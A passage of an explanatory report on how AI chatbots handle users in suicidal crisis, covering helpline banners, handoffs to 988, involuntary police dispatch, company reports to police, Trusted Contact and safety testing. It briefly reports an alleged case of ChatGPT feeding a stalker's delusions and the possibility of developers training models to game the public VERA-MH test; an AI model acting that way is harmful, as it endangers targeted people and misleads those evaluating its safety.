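Part of the reason is that typed conversations take longer. In September 2025, the average call lasted about 14 minutes, the average chat 30 and the average text conversation 53. Some counselors handle more than one typed conversation at once, which shortens the queue but divides their attention.

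Routing has improved for callers. Until September 2024, the network routed calls by area code, so a student from Ohio who called from a dormitory in Oregon could reach a counselor who knew only Ohio's clinics. The network still routes texts that way. The largest phone companies have until April 2027 to supply location data for texts, and smaller ones have until October 2028. The data will show only the phone's general area, not its exact location.

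The national backup centers work only in English, so people who contact the Spanish service stay in its queue however long the wait is.

These weaknesses matter for chatbots because their users are already typing and may prefer to continue that way. If they tap "text" instead of "call", they choose the channel with longer waits and less local help. An assistant can't assume that someone who has tapped the button has reached a counselor.

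### What the chatbots offer now

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all try to make it easier to contact a helpline, and their methods have become quite similar. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a small message, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", that appears when detectors find possible signs of distress. Users can then contact a local helpline with one click. ThroughLine, a company that keeps a worldwide directory of helplines, supplies the numbers for the user's location.

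Claude uses the same directory. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Claude's banner also links to a free safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes, and people can fill it in while they wait for a counselor. Once the banner has appeared, it doesn't return for about two hours, although Claude's replies may still include helplines. That limit probably spares people repeated interruptions. But a user might dismiss the banner while describing a bad week and mention a suicide plan an hour later, when the banner would be much more useful.

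Google has taken the opposite approach with Gemini. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, announced a "one-touch" panel that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line, or open its website. Once the panel appears, the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This design is better for someone whose danger grows as they talk.

The one-touch chat comes closest to a live connection with a counselor, but it is still only a faster cold referral. OpenAI and Anthropic state that they don't send users' conversations to helplines, and Google doesn't mention doing so in its announcement. The counselor therefore has no history to read, and the user has to explain everything again. The companies have good privacy reasons for this, since many people would stop confiding in a chatbot that might forward what they wrote. Sending the counselor a short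 summary that the user has read and approved would avoid most of the privacy problem.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature brings in another person, but it isn't a warm transfer. OpenAI gives the user conversation starters, but nobody stays with the user until the contact responds. The contact must also accept an invitation before the feature works, so a user who finds it during a crisis may not be able to use it right away. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup could be challenging for someone in crisis.

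### Do the links work, and do people use them?

A link helps only if it appears, leads to the right service and gets used. Tests have found problems with whether links appear and where they lead. Moen's *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026) cites a published test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Moen's page belongs to a company that has its own mental health app, so the company has an interest in such results.

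For a podcast, the journalist Stephanie Hepburn told four chatbots that she was overwhelmed and having thoughts of not wanting to be here, and later that she wanted to end her life. She reports in *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?* that Claude and Gemini gave the 988 number both times. ChatGPT's text version gave 988 immediately, but its voice mode gave no number either time. When she asked the voice mode why, it offered the Lifeline's old ten-digit number, which still works but is much harder to remember.

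When one tester mentioned suicide on Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, it stopped the conversation and showed a pop-up, but she needed several clicks to reach any help. This was one person's informal test, and the products have probably changed since. It still shows why companies should test every way of using a product, including voice.

Wrong numbers are a bigger danger outside the United States. A model trained mostly on American text may suggest 988 to a user in London, where it won't reach a crisis line. Phone numbers also go out of date. ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* states that half of the helpline information on some commonly used websites is wrong. ThroughLine sells a maintained directory, so its estimate should be treated with caution, but such a directory is clearly safer than a model's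 memory. The directory should supply the number in the model's replies as well as in the banner.

There is very little evidence on whether people use the links. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, knows of only one study. About a third of the users in that study said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many contacted a crisis service, and Insel says in *Chatbot Safety* that the real share was probably far lower. Nobody in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reported contacting a helpline, but few of those people were actively suicidal.

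The companies can count how many users tap the button, and a crisis line could count how many of those people reach a counselor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give neither number in their descriptions of these features. Until they publish these numbers, the recognition-action gap that DistressBench measured shows only what chatbots write, not whether anyone gets help as a result.

### AI systems that already transfer callers

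Some American dispatch centers use AI voice systems to answer their non-emergency lines, where people report noisy parties, badly parked cars or lost property. If a caller describes an emergency, the system has to pass the call to a human dispatcher.

This transfer is simpler than one from a chatbot to 988. The caller is already on the phone, the dispatcher works for the same center, and one agency is responsible for both. The transfer needs no new agreement with an outside service, and supervisors can listen to the recording.

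Recognizing the emergency is harder. People choose the non-emergency number because they think their problem can wait, and some of them are wrong. A man may calmly report that his elderly neighbor hasn't opened her door since Sunday. A system that checks only for words like "gun" or "fire" would miss that call, but transferring every doubtful call would send dispatchers much of the work the system was supposed to take from them. This is again a choice between under-triage and over-triage, and a center should lean towards over-triage because a dispatcher can end an unnecessary transfer in seconds.

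Nebraska's rule about who owns a call would suit these systems. The AI system would keep the caller on the line until a dispatcher accepted the call, tell the dispatcher what the caller had said, and give the center a number to call if the connection dropped. The center should also review a sample of the calls the system handled itself, because emergencies it missed won't appear among the transfers.

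A general chatbot has no dispatcher nearby and no agreed point at which a human must step in. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Guidance for Individuals Receiving Assistance and Services* notes that there is currently no threshold for when a conversation with an AI companion needs human intervention. A company that wants to transfer users will have to set that threshold with the service that receives them.

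### What an assistant can do by itself

An assistant in an ordinary chat window can do more than show a phone number, even without an agreement with a crisis line. The table compares what it can do alone with what such an agreement would add.

| Step | The assistant alone | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who should take over | Suggests 911, a crisis line, a doctor or a friend | Applies a threshold agreed with the crisis line |
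| Explain the handover and ask | Can do this fully | No change |
| Reach the next helper | Gives the right number, which the user has to dial or tap | Uses a direct connection that skips the menu |
| Pass on the facts | Drafts a message for the user to send | Sends a summary that the user has approved |
| Confirm | Asks the user whether somebody has answered | Gets a signal that a counselor has accepted |
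| Leave | Stops when the user says a counselor is there | Stops when the counselor confirms |
| Check afterwards | Can ask only if the user comes back | Learns whether the handover succeeded, if the user agrees |

Drafting the first message is probably the most useful of these. OpenAI suggests that nervous users begin with "I've never done this before. Can you help?", and Anthropic offers similar lines. These make it easier to start, but they don't describe the user's situation. An assistant that has been talking to the user for half an hour can write something better, such as "I've been thinking about suicide tonight. I haven't hurt myself. I'm alone, and I've been drinking." The user can change it, then paste it into a text to 988 or read it aloud. The counselor gets much of what a dispatcher would have passed on, without the company sharing anything.

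The assistant can also explain what will happen when the user contacts a crisis line. A caller to 988 first hears a menu, and someone who texts or chats gets a short survey before the conversation begins. A person who has worked up the courage to ask for help might take the survey as a sign that nobody is there. If the user is afraid to call, the assistant can play the counselor and let them practice. It should keep this to a minute or so, because rehearsing can become a way to put off calling.

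The assistant should then stay in the conversation. It can ask the user to keep the chat open, tell them that a reply to a text sometimes takes several minutes, and suggest calling if nobody has replied after five. While they wait, it can help with the safety plan. Once the user says a counselor has answered, the assistant should stop asking questions, for the same reason it should leave CPR instructions to the dispatcher.

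Companies have to make sure the product allows this. In an older test by CrisisTalk, a writer told Claude they were suicidal and needed help right now, and got a notice that they had reached their message limit. No dispatcher would end a call because the caller had used up an allowance. A company can exempt these conversations from message limits at little cost.

If the user has already hurt themselves, most of this preparation would waste time. They need to call the emergency number first, and the assistant should keep writing until they say someone has answered.

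Nobody has tested whether this help gets more people through to a counselor. A company could test it fairly easily by giving some users only the banner and others the banner with a drafted message, then asking a crisis line to count the contacts that arrive. The assistant's version also depends on the person in crisis making the connection. Someone too drunk, frightened or ashamed to press a button needs a helper who can do it for them.

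### What an agreement would involve

Insel wants AI companies to build warm handoffs to crisis services, provide people who book appointments for users, and create ways to alert a human when someone is at high risk. Companies already commonly use technology that passes a customer support chat to a person. The difficulty is deciding who is responsible for what.

SAMHSA's *988 & 911* (2025), a guide to cooperation between the two services, suggests that the partners would need a written agreement on each side's role, shared definitions of risk levels, rules on what information they may exchange, a division of liability and a way to report transfers that go wrong. SAMHSA found few cases in which coordination between 988 and 911 had led to legal trouble, and notes that American health privacy law doesn't stop the two from sharing information during a transfer.

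An AI company can't assume it would be equally safe. Laws in Washington, Kansas and North Dakota protect crisis workers from liability if they act in good faith, but these laws were written for crisis services. The company would also need an agreement in every country where it offered transfers. Within the United States, it would make more sense to negotiate with Vibrant, which runs the 988 network, than with 200 separate centers.

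### Could the crisis lines cope?

The most serious objection to automatic transfers is that they might overwhelm the people who answer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Insel assumes that 16 to 18 percent of the people who seek psychological support from ChatGPT are American. If the same share holds for the 1.2 million, about 200,000 of them are American. The 988 network receives roughly 160,000 contacts a week, so transferring all of these Americans would more than double its load.

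If each transfer took 30 minutes, like the average 988 chat, counselors would need about 100,000 extra hours a week, or somewhat less if they handled several chats at once. The number of users and the American share are both rough estimates, and some of these people already contact 988. But even a much smaller surge can strain the service. In June and July 2024, advertising and system improvements brought in many more texts and chats, and waits grew longer and answer rates fell. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed already struggled to recruit and keep staff.

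False alarms would make other callers wait longer. A detector that flags song lyrics or a novelist's research would put those users in the same queue as a person who is about to act, and that person might give up before a counselor answered.

This is a strong argument against transferring everyone automatically, but a weaker one against offering a transfer. If one in ten of those 200,000 people accepted, 988 would get about 20,000 more contacts a week, an increase of roughly an eighth. That is a lot, but the network has grown by far more since 2022. Some of these people are the ones the Lifeline exists to reach, so the number who might call seems a poor reason to keep them away.

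Companies that send people to crisis lines should help pay for the counselors. Google's charity, Google.org, has promised crisis lines $30 million over three years, or about $10 million a year worldwide. By comparison, Vibrant's federal award of May 2026 alone was $255 million. Google.org is also putting $4 million into a partnership with ReflexAI, which uses simulated conversations to train helpline staff and volunteers. Faster training would help, but centers still need money to employ people afterwards.

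A sensible trial would start with one center and a limited number of transfers an hour. The assistant would offer a transfer only to adults who seemed to be in serious danger, and only while a counselor was free. If no counselor accepted the chat within two minutes, the assistant would tell the user, keep talking and help them call 988 or someone who could come over.

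## When may a helper act without the person's consent?

In most handovers, the person agrees to what happens next. But if a crisis counselor believes that someone is about to die, and the person refuses all help or stops answering, the counselor can ask 911 to send police or an ambulance without the person's consent. People who run crisis lines, and people who have used them, disagree strongly about whether a counselor should ever do this.

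### What 988 requires

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) gives counselors three steps to follow, in order, when a person is at imminent risk or has already begun a suicide attempt:

1. Engage the person in making themselves safer.
2. Work with them to find the least invasive measure that will keep them safe.
3. Send emergency responders without consent, as a last resort, if the person still can't or won't protect themselves or if an attempt is already in progress.

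In the second step, a friend might come to sit with the person, a relative might drive them to a clinic, or a mobile crisis team might visit. Each center must find out which alternatives exist locally before it calls 911 for anyone. In the third step, once the conditions are met, the counselor is both allowed and required to request responders "with or without" the person's consent, even if the counselor personally believes people have a right to refuse.

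A person is at imminent risk if the counselor believes, from what they have heard, that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. An attempt is in progress if the person has already done something to try to die, or something that could kill them regardless of intent. According to the 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide, this can be hard to judge, for instance when someone has made preparations but isn't yet hurt. In such cases, the counselor must keep working on the person's safety before sending anyone.

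An intervention counts as involuntary if the person hasn't agreed to it or is medically unable to agree. These cases are morally very different, because sending an ambulance to someone unconscious doesn't override a decision, while sending police to someone who has just said no does. An intervention is voluntary only if the person asked for it or agreed freely, so someone who gives in to "accept the ambulance or I'll send the police" hasn't really consented. A supervisor must be available at all hours to help with these decisions, and the policy recommends that counselors get approval first.

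### How often counselors send responders

Vibrant has long reported that fewer than 2 percent of calls lead to contact with emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for Vibrant, examines the data behind that figure. From October 2019 to September 2023, the local centers that reported data sent responders in 38,759 of 1,968,317 answered calls, or 2.0 percent. The person had agreed in 16,779 of these cases and had not in 16,402. In the rest, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether they had consented.

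About half of the dispatches where consent is known were involuntary, which is roughly one in every 120 calls. If that rate has stayed the same, 988 sent responders without consent about 3,400 times in September 2025, when it answered around 414,000 calls.

Centers differ widely around this average. Drapeau notes that in a 2007 sample, one center sent responders in 0.5 percent of its calls and another in 8.5 percent. Their callers may have differed, and so may their interpretations of "imminent." The newer data also have problems, because centers chose whether to report and counted cases differently, and the number reporting fell from 92 to 20 by the last quarter.

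### The case against sending anyone

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline for transgender people, does not send responders unless the caller agrees. Its report *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for "the end of non-consensual interventions" and for more money for crisis care that depends on consent. The report draws on an original survey and interviews about people's experiences with crisis hotlines.

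It also recommends that crisis lines be transparent. If 988 sends the police without telling the caller, the caller has no chance to object, or to explain why a visit would be dangerous, before they arrive. The three steps in 988's policy don't include telling the person that responders are on their way.

In 2024, 988 Lifeline conceded much of the critics' case when it published an explanation of why its counselors sometimes involve the police. 988 requires counselors to be taught that police are armed and that encounters with people in distress can end in injury or death. It acknowledges that these harms fall disproportionately on Black and Indigenous people, other people of color, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. A visit can also reveal a young person's sexuality to their family or put someone at greater risk from a violent partner. The person may be billed for an ambulance and a hospital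 stay, even though money trouble may be part of why they called.

A bad experience can also stop someone from asking for help again, and fear of one can stop people from calling at all. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41 percent worried that using 988 would bring the police, and 40 percent worried about a forced trip to the hospital. The poll doesn't show how many would avoid 988 for that reason. If even a small share did, the line could lose more chances to help than it gains from involuntary visits.

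Samaritans, which runs the best-known listening service in the UK and Ireland, puts more weight on self-determination. Its volunteers aim to let callers make their own decisions wherever possible, even about suicide, with exceptions such as a child in danger or a caller who can no longer decide. The argument for this is practical as well as moral, because a caller who knows that the volunteer won't send anyone can be honest about how close they are to acting, which gives the volunteer a better chance of changing their mind.

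### The case for intervening

The Lifeline wrote its rule because some counselors had done too little. Mishara and colleagues monitored calls that included 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counselors sent emergency services in six of them, according to Drapeau. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counselor did nothing to get the caller rescued. A network that advertises itself as suicide prevention could hardly let each counselor decide whether to send help.

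*Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, a 2015 paper by Draper, Murphy and several colleagues, defends the policy that followed. It treats sending help without consent, then called "active rescue", as one part of an approach that also includes active engagement and cooperation with emergency services. A uniform policy also gives callers a more predictable service. The network dropped the term in 2022, but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new policy is functionally "not that different".

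The 988 Lifeline gives three reasons for overriding a refusal of help. Most suicidal people are unsure about dying until the very end, and someone who contacts a suicide prevention service has shown some wish to be stopped. Severe distress also narrows people's thinking, so they can't see other ways to reduce their pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgment further. On this view, someone who refuses help may not want the same thing a week later.

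Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can tell that a suicide is imminent. The psychiatrist Robert Simon, whom Drapeau quotes, wrote that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists", because the risk changes from minute to minute. If so, counselors will sometimes send police to people who would have survived without them. But the changing risk is also a reason to intervene, because someone who gets through the worst hour may no longer want to die.

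The case for intervening is far stronger when an attempt is already in progress, because the helper has much less to predict, and especially if the person can no longer answer. It is weakest when the person is still talking, hasn't hurt themselves and refuses help. Counselors seem to roughly follow this pattern. Gould and colleagues studied 491 imminent-risk calls. Counselors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6 percent of them, and in 47.5 percent of those where an attempt was already in progress.

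### What happens after responders are sent

Counselors can't assume that responders will reach the person. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) reports that at a New York center, nearly a third of callers were not seen or taken to hospital after the center requested a rescue. In Drapeau's more recent data, about one dispatch in seven ended without responders finding the person. This is one reason 988 centers must now confirm that responders made contact.

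There is much less evidence on whether people are better off after responders find them. Drapeau's figures show how many dispatches there were but not how many people survived, and the 2025 interviews with suicidal callers excluded anyone who had needed emergency services. 988 Lifeline itself refers to "the questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response for suicide prevention".

Some emergency visits made without consent must save lives, because an ambulance can treat someone who has already hurt themselves. Nobody knows how many suicides the visits prevent among people who haven't, or how many people they drive away from crisis lines. Researchers couldn't ethically withhold help at random to find out, but they could interview people some months after a visit. They could also compare areas where the police respond with similar areas where a mental health team goes instead.

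### When the danger is to somebody else

AI companies already report some users to the authorities, mainly to protect other people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff then read it in context. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a user talks about harming themselves, ChatGPT is supposed to guide them towards help instead.

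This division makes sense if the main objection to intervening is that the person hasn't consented. An adult may have some right to refuse protection from themselves, but they can't refuse it on behalf of someone they plan to attack.

Police allege that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" at the time (O'Leary, 2026). Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

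OpenAI had started to loosen its criteria some months before the letter. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before it refers an account, and O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and, because the attacker had opened a second account, better detection of banned users who return.

A lawsuit filed in April raises the question of whether a company should also warn the intended victim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a complaint against OpenAI by an anonymous woman, "Jane Doe". She alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her. According to the complaint, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" but restored it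 the next day after a human review, although his chats named people he was targeting. She also alleges that OpenAI warned none of them. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

Therapists in California have had a duty to protect identifiable victims since the *Tarasoff* case in the 1970s. An AI company is less able to judge a threat because its reviewers have never met the user. But if what Doe says is accurate, OpenAI already had the names and had judged the account dangerous enough to deactivate, so uncertainty alone would hardly excuse its silence.

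Since then, OpenAI has disclosed many more reports. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company hasn't said how many led to charges or turned out to be mistakes. Anthropic has also reported a user to the police at least once. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who now faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

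These reports travel slowly and can leave out context. Rijo writes that OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his son, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. Police arrested the farmer and held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators got only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. In a Florida case, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), the FBI passed a man's threats against his former girlfriend to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest. He later pleaded guilty. A process that takes days may still prevent a planned attack, but it would not help someone who might die tonight.

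### Why a chatbot would send police to the wrong people

If an AI company followed 988's rule and had responders sent to suicidal users, it would have far more false alarms than 988, because almost none of its users are in danger at any given time.

ABC7 Bay Area reported 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million of whom show signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 3.4 percent of answered calls at the 988 centers in Drapeau's data involved imminent risk. If the same share of the 1.2 million are at imminent risk, that is about 40,000 people a week, or one user in 20,000.

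Suppose a very good detector catches 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. Suppose also that human reviewers read every flagged chat and pass on 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false ones.

| | At imminent risk | Not at imminent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a week | 40,000 | about 800 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 36,000 | 800,000 |
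| Passed on by reviewers | 32,400 | 40,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the flags are right. After human review, 55 percent of the visits would still go to people who were not at imminent risk. If 17 percent of the users are American, police would make about 6,800 unnecessary visits a week in the United States. 988 makes perhaps 800 involuntary dispatches a week, including the justified ones. At five minutes per chat, the review would take about 70,000 hours a week.

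Among 1,000 callers to 988, the detector would correctly flag about 30 of the 34 people at imminent risk and wrongly flag about one other person. It does badly on ChatGPT only because such people are so rare there.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 instead, and nothing else changed, nearly nine in ten visits would be justified. Before a company sends responders, it should therefore have to publish its false-alarm rate, measured on ordinary conversations, which include plenty of song lyrics, novels and black humor.

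A 988 counselor can also correct a mistake by talking to the person, which the company's reviewers may be unable to do. The reviewers are like a counselor whose caller is worried about somebody else. In calls from the person at risk, voluntary dispatches slightly outnumbered involuntary ones in most of Drapeau's data. In calls about a third person, involuntary dispatches were clearly more common, with 1,316 compared to 744 voluntary ones between April and September 2021. A helper who can't speak to the person at risk has more difficulty getting their agreement and can more easily assume the worst.

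### Location and trust

Responders also need an address. Since 2012, Lifeline centers have been required to have a way to identify a caller's number during the call, but responders still can't find everyone. A chatbot company may have an email address, a billing address and a rough location from the internet connection. The billing address could be a parent's home, and the location could appear to be in another country. Police who go to the wrong house frighten a stranger and don't help the user.

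Users may also stop telling chatbots the truth. Huxiu argues that people who fear being reported will censor themselves, so the company would fail to notice those who most need help. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. The fear might spread well beyond the few people who get a visit.

988's best argument for intervening is also weaker for AI assistants. Somebody who calls a suicide prevention line has chosen a service that exists to keep people alive, which is some evidence that they are ambivalent about dying. Someone who has been using ChatGPT for job applications and mentions suicide one night hasn't made that choice, so the company can't claim that they came to it to be stopped. The other arguments still apply, because distress can narrow this person's thinking as much as a caller's.

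### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, introduced in May 2026, avoids several of these problems because it notifies someone the user has chosen. That person has a week to accept the invitation, and either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

If the automated monitoring later detects signs of a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no chat goes to human review under the feature unless the user has received this warning. This addresses one of the main complaints about 988, that help can arrive without notice.

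Trained reviewers then read the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. The message says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but doesn't quote the chat. The sample message adds that the contact is not responsible for keeping the person safe.

Alerting a friend by mistake does much less harm than sending the police by mistake, because the result is an awkward phone call. A friend also usually knows where the user lives. But an hour's delay is far too long if someone has already hurt themselves, and the friend may be asleep. OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service.

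The larger problem may be that few people know about Trusted Contact. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account got no prompt either. When she asked the voice mode about the feature, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a typing user who seems suicidal. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell what share of users the feature covers.

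### Agreeing in advance or in the moment

People who choose a contact when they are not in crisis can think about who would react well. In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside's organization, people who had been suicidal wanted to set up such a contact "while they were thinking clearly". In a crisis, they may feel that they are a burden to everyone. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never spoken about suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to set up a contact when a chatbot suggests it.

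Some users want an immediate connection to a human, while others like that idea least of all. Asking for consent in advance also means a company doesn't have to guess which kind of user it is dealing with. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would ideally offer Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency, and a prompt when someone opens an account would be an easy way to do it.

But people can't foresee every crisis. A woman who names her husband as her contact in May may be writing about his violence in October, and an automatic message to him could put her in danger. Consent given during the crisis is better informed, because she knows who is safe to contact then. The warning helps only if she sees it in time and thinks to change her settings. ChatGPT should ask her, "Is it still all right to contact him?", and the reviewers should look for signs that it isn't.

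If a user agreed in advance to let the company alert a trusted contact, but now says no without giving a reason, the company has to decide whether the earlier consent still counts. OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, presumably even after being warned that the contact may be alerted, so they can withdraw consent in the situation they gave it for. That weakens the protection, but people may be more willing to sign up if they can leave. A company could also let users choose a stricter version in advance, in which removing a contact takes effect only after a day. That version would need an exception for a contact who has become dangerous.

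The form in 988's guidance for reviewing interventions includes looking for a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which people with a mental illness record what treatment they want in a future crisis. An AI company could offer something similar for when a user writes that they have already hurt themselves and then stops replying, which is when waiting is most dangerous. The user could store an address in advance and choose whether the company may give it to emergency services in that situation. The company would then not have to guess the user's location or wishes, but it would need someone on duty to make the call.

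## Who checks that the limits are kept?

988 Lifeline requires a supervisor to review every request a counselor makes for emergency responders, even if the caller agreed to the visit. Ideally, the supervisor does this within 72 hours and together with the counselor. Supervisors, trainers and quality reviewers must pass the same core courses as counselors, so the reviewer should know the rules the counselor was trying to follow.

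This is a manageable amount of work. In the figures Drapeau compiled, local centers sent responders in 2 percent of the calls they answered. If that share still held in September 2025, they sent responders about 8,300 times that month, or roughly 40 times per center.

But the rule covers only cases in which a counselor acted. In ten calls, Mishara's team overheard a suicide attempt and the counselor did nothing to get the caller rescued. The rule would not have led anyone to review those calls, because nobody asked for responders. To find mistakes like these, a center has to listen to ordinary calls as well.

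### How dispatch centers score calls

Dispatch centers can check fairly easily that the limits are kept, because they have a recording of each call and an approved text to compare it with. ASTM has a separate standard, F1560, for managing dispatchers. According to the summary from BSI, the British standards organization, practice with a protocol "is not sufficient in itself" to keep a dispatcher's work medically correct. The standard therefore also covers hiring, continuing education, performance evaluation and recertification, which dispatchers typically need every two years.

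*EMD Call Review* (2019), a procedure from the sheriff's office in Santa Barbara County, California, describes how a review works. A quality coordinator scores the call and writes a report. The dispatch supervisor then listens to the recording with the protocol open, writes down their own findings and discusses any differences with the dispatcher.

A review can find an error that the dispatcher doesn't recognize as one. *Ask Doc* (Clawson and Miko, 2020) describes a call from a payphone in a run-down part of a Californian city. The caller said a man lying there "can't see or can't breathe or something". The dispatcher, an experienced firefighter, coded it as an unknown problem. When reviewers suggested he should have coded it as difficulty breathing, he called the caller an idiot and told them to look at where the call came from. Without the review, he would probably have treated the next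 such caller the same way.

Skipping questions also tends to lead to wrong priorities. *Quality Assurance* (Scott, 2023) describes a 1990 analysis of calls to the Los Angeles City Fire Department. Dispatchers chose the right priority in 93.2 percent of the cases where they followed the questions most closely, and in 36.5 percent of those where they followed them least. With only four priority levels, guessing would have been right about 25 percent of the time. Chaotic calls may explain some of the difference, because they make it hard both to ask the questions and to choose the right priority.

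### Does feedback make dispatchers follow the protocol?

Clawson, Cady and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of a Comprehensive Quality Management Process on Compliance With Protocol*, tested whether feedback helped dispatchers at one center follow protocol. The dispatchers worked for two months without feedback on their performance, then two months with it. Their average compliance score rose from 76.4 to 96.2 percent, and five of the six areas scored showed similar improvements.

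The study had no comparison group, and three of its four authors worked for Medical Priority Consultants, the company behind the protocol. It measured only whether dispatchers followed the protocol, not whether patients did better. Still, a rise of 20 points in a few months is hard to explain without the feedback.

*Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, a Danish audit, comes closer to measuring what happens to patients. It covers almost 200,000 emergency calls and examines the deaths of people who died the same day and whom the dispatcher had not given the highest urgency. The auditors judged none of these deaths clearly preventable and 18 potentially preventable. In 13 of the 18, the dispatcher had not followed the protocol.

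Dispatchers departed from the protocol in 72 percent of these deaths, but that figure means little without knowing how often they depart from it when nothing goes wrong. In a Norwegian study that the audit cites, dispatchers departed from their protocol in about 25 percent of calls. If Danish dispatchers were similar, departures were nearly three times as common among these deaths as in calls generally. The two countries' protocols differ, so the comparison is rough.

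A center can also use patient records to choose which calls to review. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle*, which describes a Swedish training program, recommends auditing the call for every cardiac arrest in the national resuscitation register. The dispatcher who took the call reviews it and gets individual feedback from an instructor or supervisor. Because the register lists patients who actually had a cardiac arrest, the audit includes calls in which the dispatcher missed it.

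Not every center gives its staff this kind of feedback. A dispatcher interviewed for *Medical dispatchers’ perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* said, "I assume that my level is good, because I haven’t heard the opposite".

Supervisors can't see everything, either. For *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, Neville (2025) interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a text-only American service. The service gives volunteers resources that experts have checked, but some also asked ChatGPT how to respond to a particular crisis. One pasted parts of real conversations into it. A supervisor who later reads the transcript sees what the volunteer sent, but not where the advice came from.

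### What can a test before release catch?

AI developers rely heavily on testing a model before they release it. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents a free, open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. The researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health care company.

An AI model plays 100 users, whose profiles clinicians helped to design. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at no risk. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per user, each with up to 30 turns. A second AI model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the most serious faults.

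The questions cover whether the chatbot notices a possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, responds supportively and keeps within the limits of an AI. Its behavior on each counts as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. As with a scored emergency call, the developer learns which step the chatbot got wrong. Unlike in DistressBench, the simulated user reacts to what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot can learn something by asking a good question.

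In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the same conversations, and their agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI judge's ratings matched theirs about as closely. However, the clinicians also worked for Spring Health, and clinicians from elsewhere might apply the same questions differently.

VERA-MH tests only the text of the chatbot's replies. It leaves out banners and human reviewers, so it can't show whether a helpline button appears or whether anyone reads an alert. In the test, the chatbot also remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. The simulated users write in English and mostly reflect American life. Because the 100 profiles are public, a developer could train a model to do well on them, as Belli and colleagues acknowledge.

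Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's model costs only around $220, so a regulator or a newspaper could repeat the test after every update without asking the company to do it.

### Have long conversations become safer?

Crisis lines have some natural protection against a conversation that slowly goes wrong. The average 988 text conversation lasts 53 minutes, and a person who writes again the next night will probably reach a different counselor. A chatbot user can continue the same conversation for weeks.

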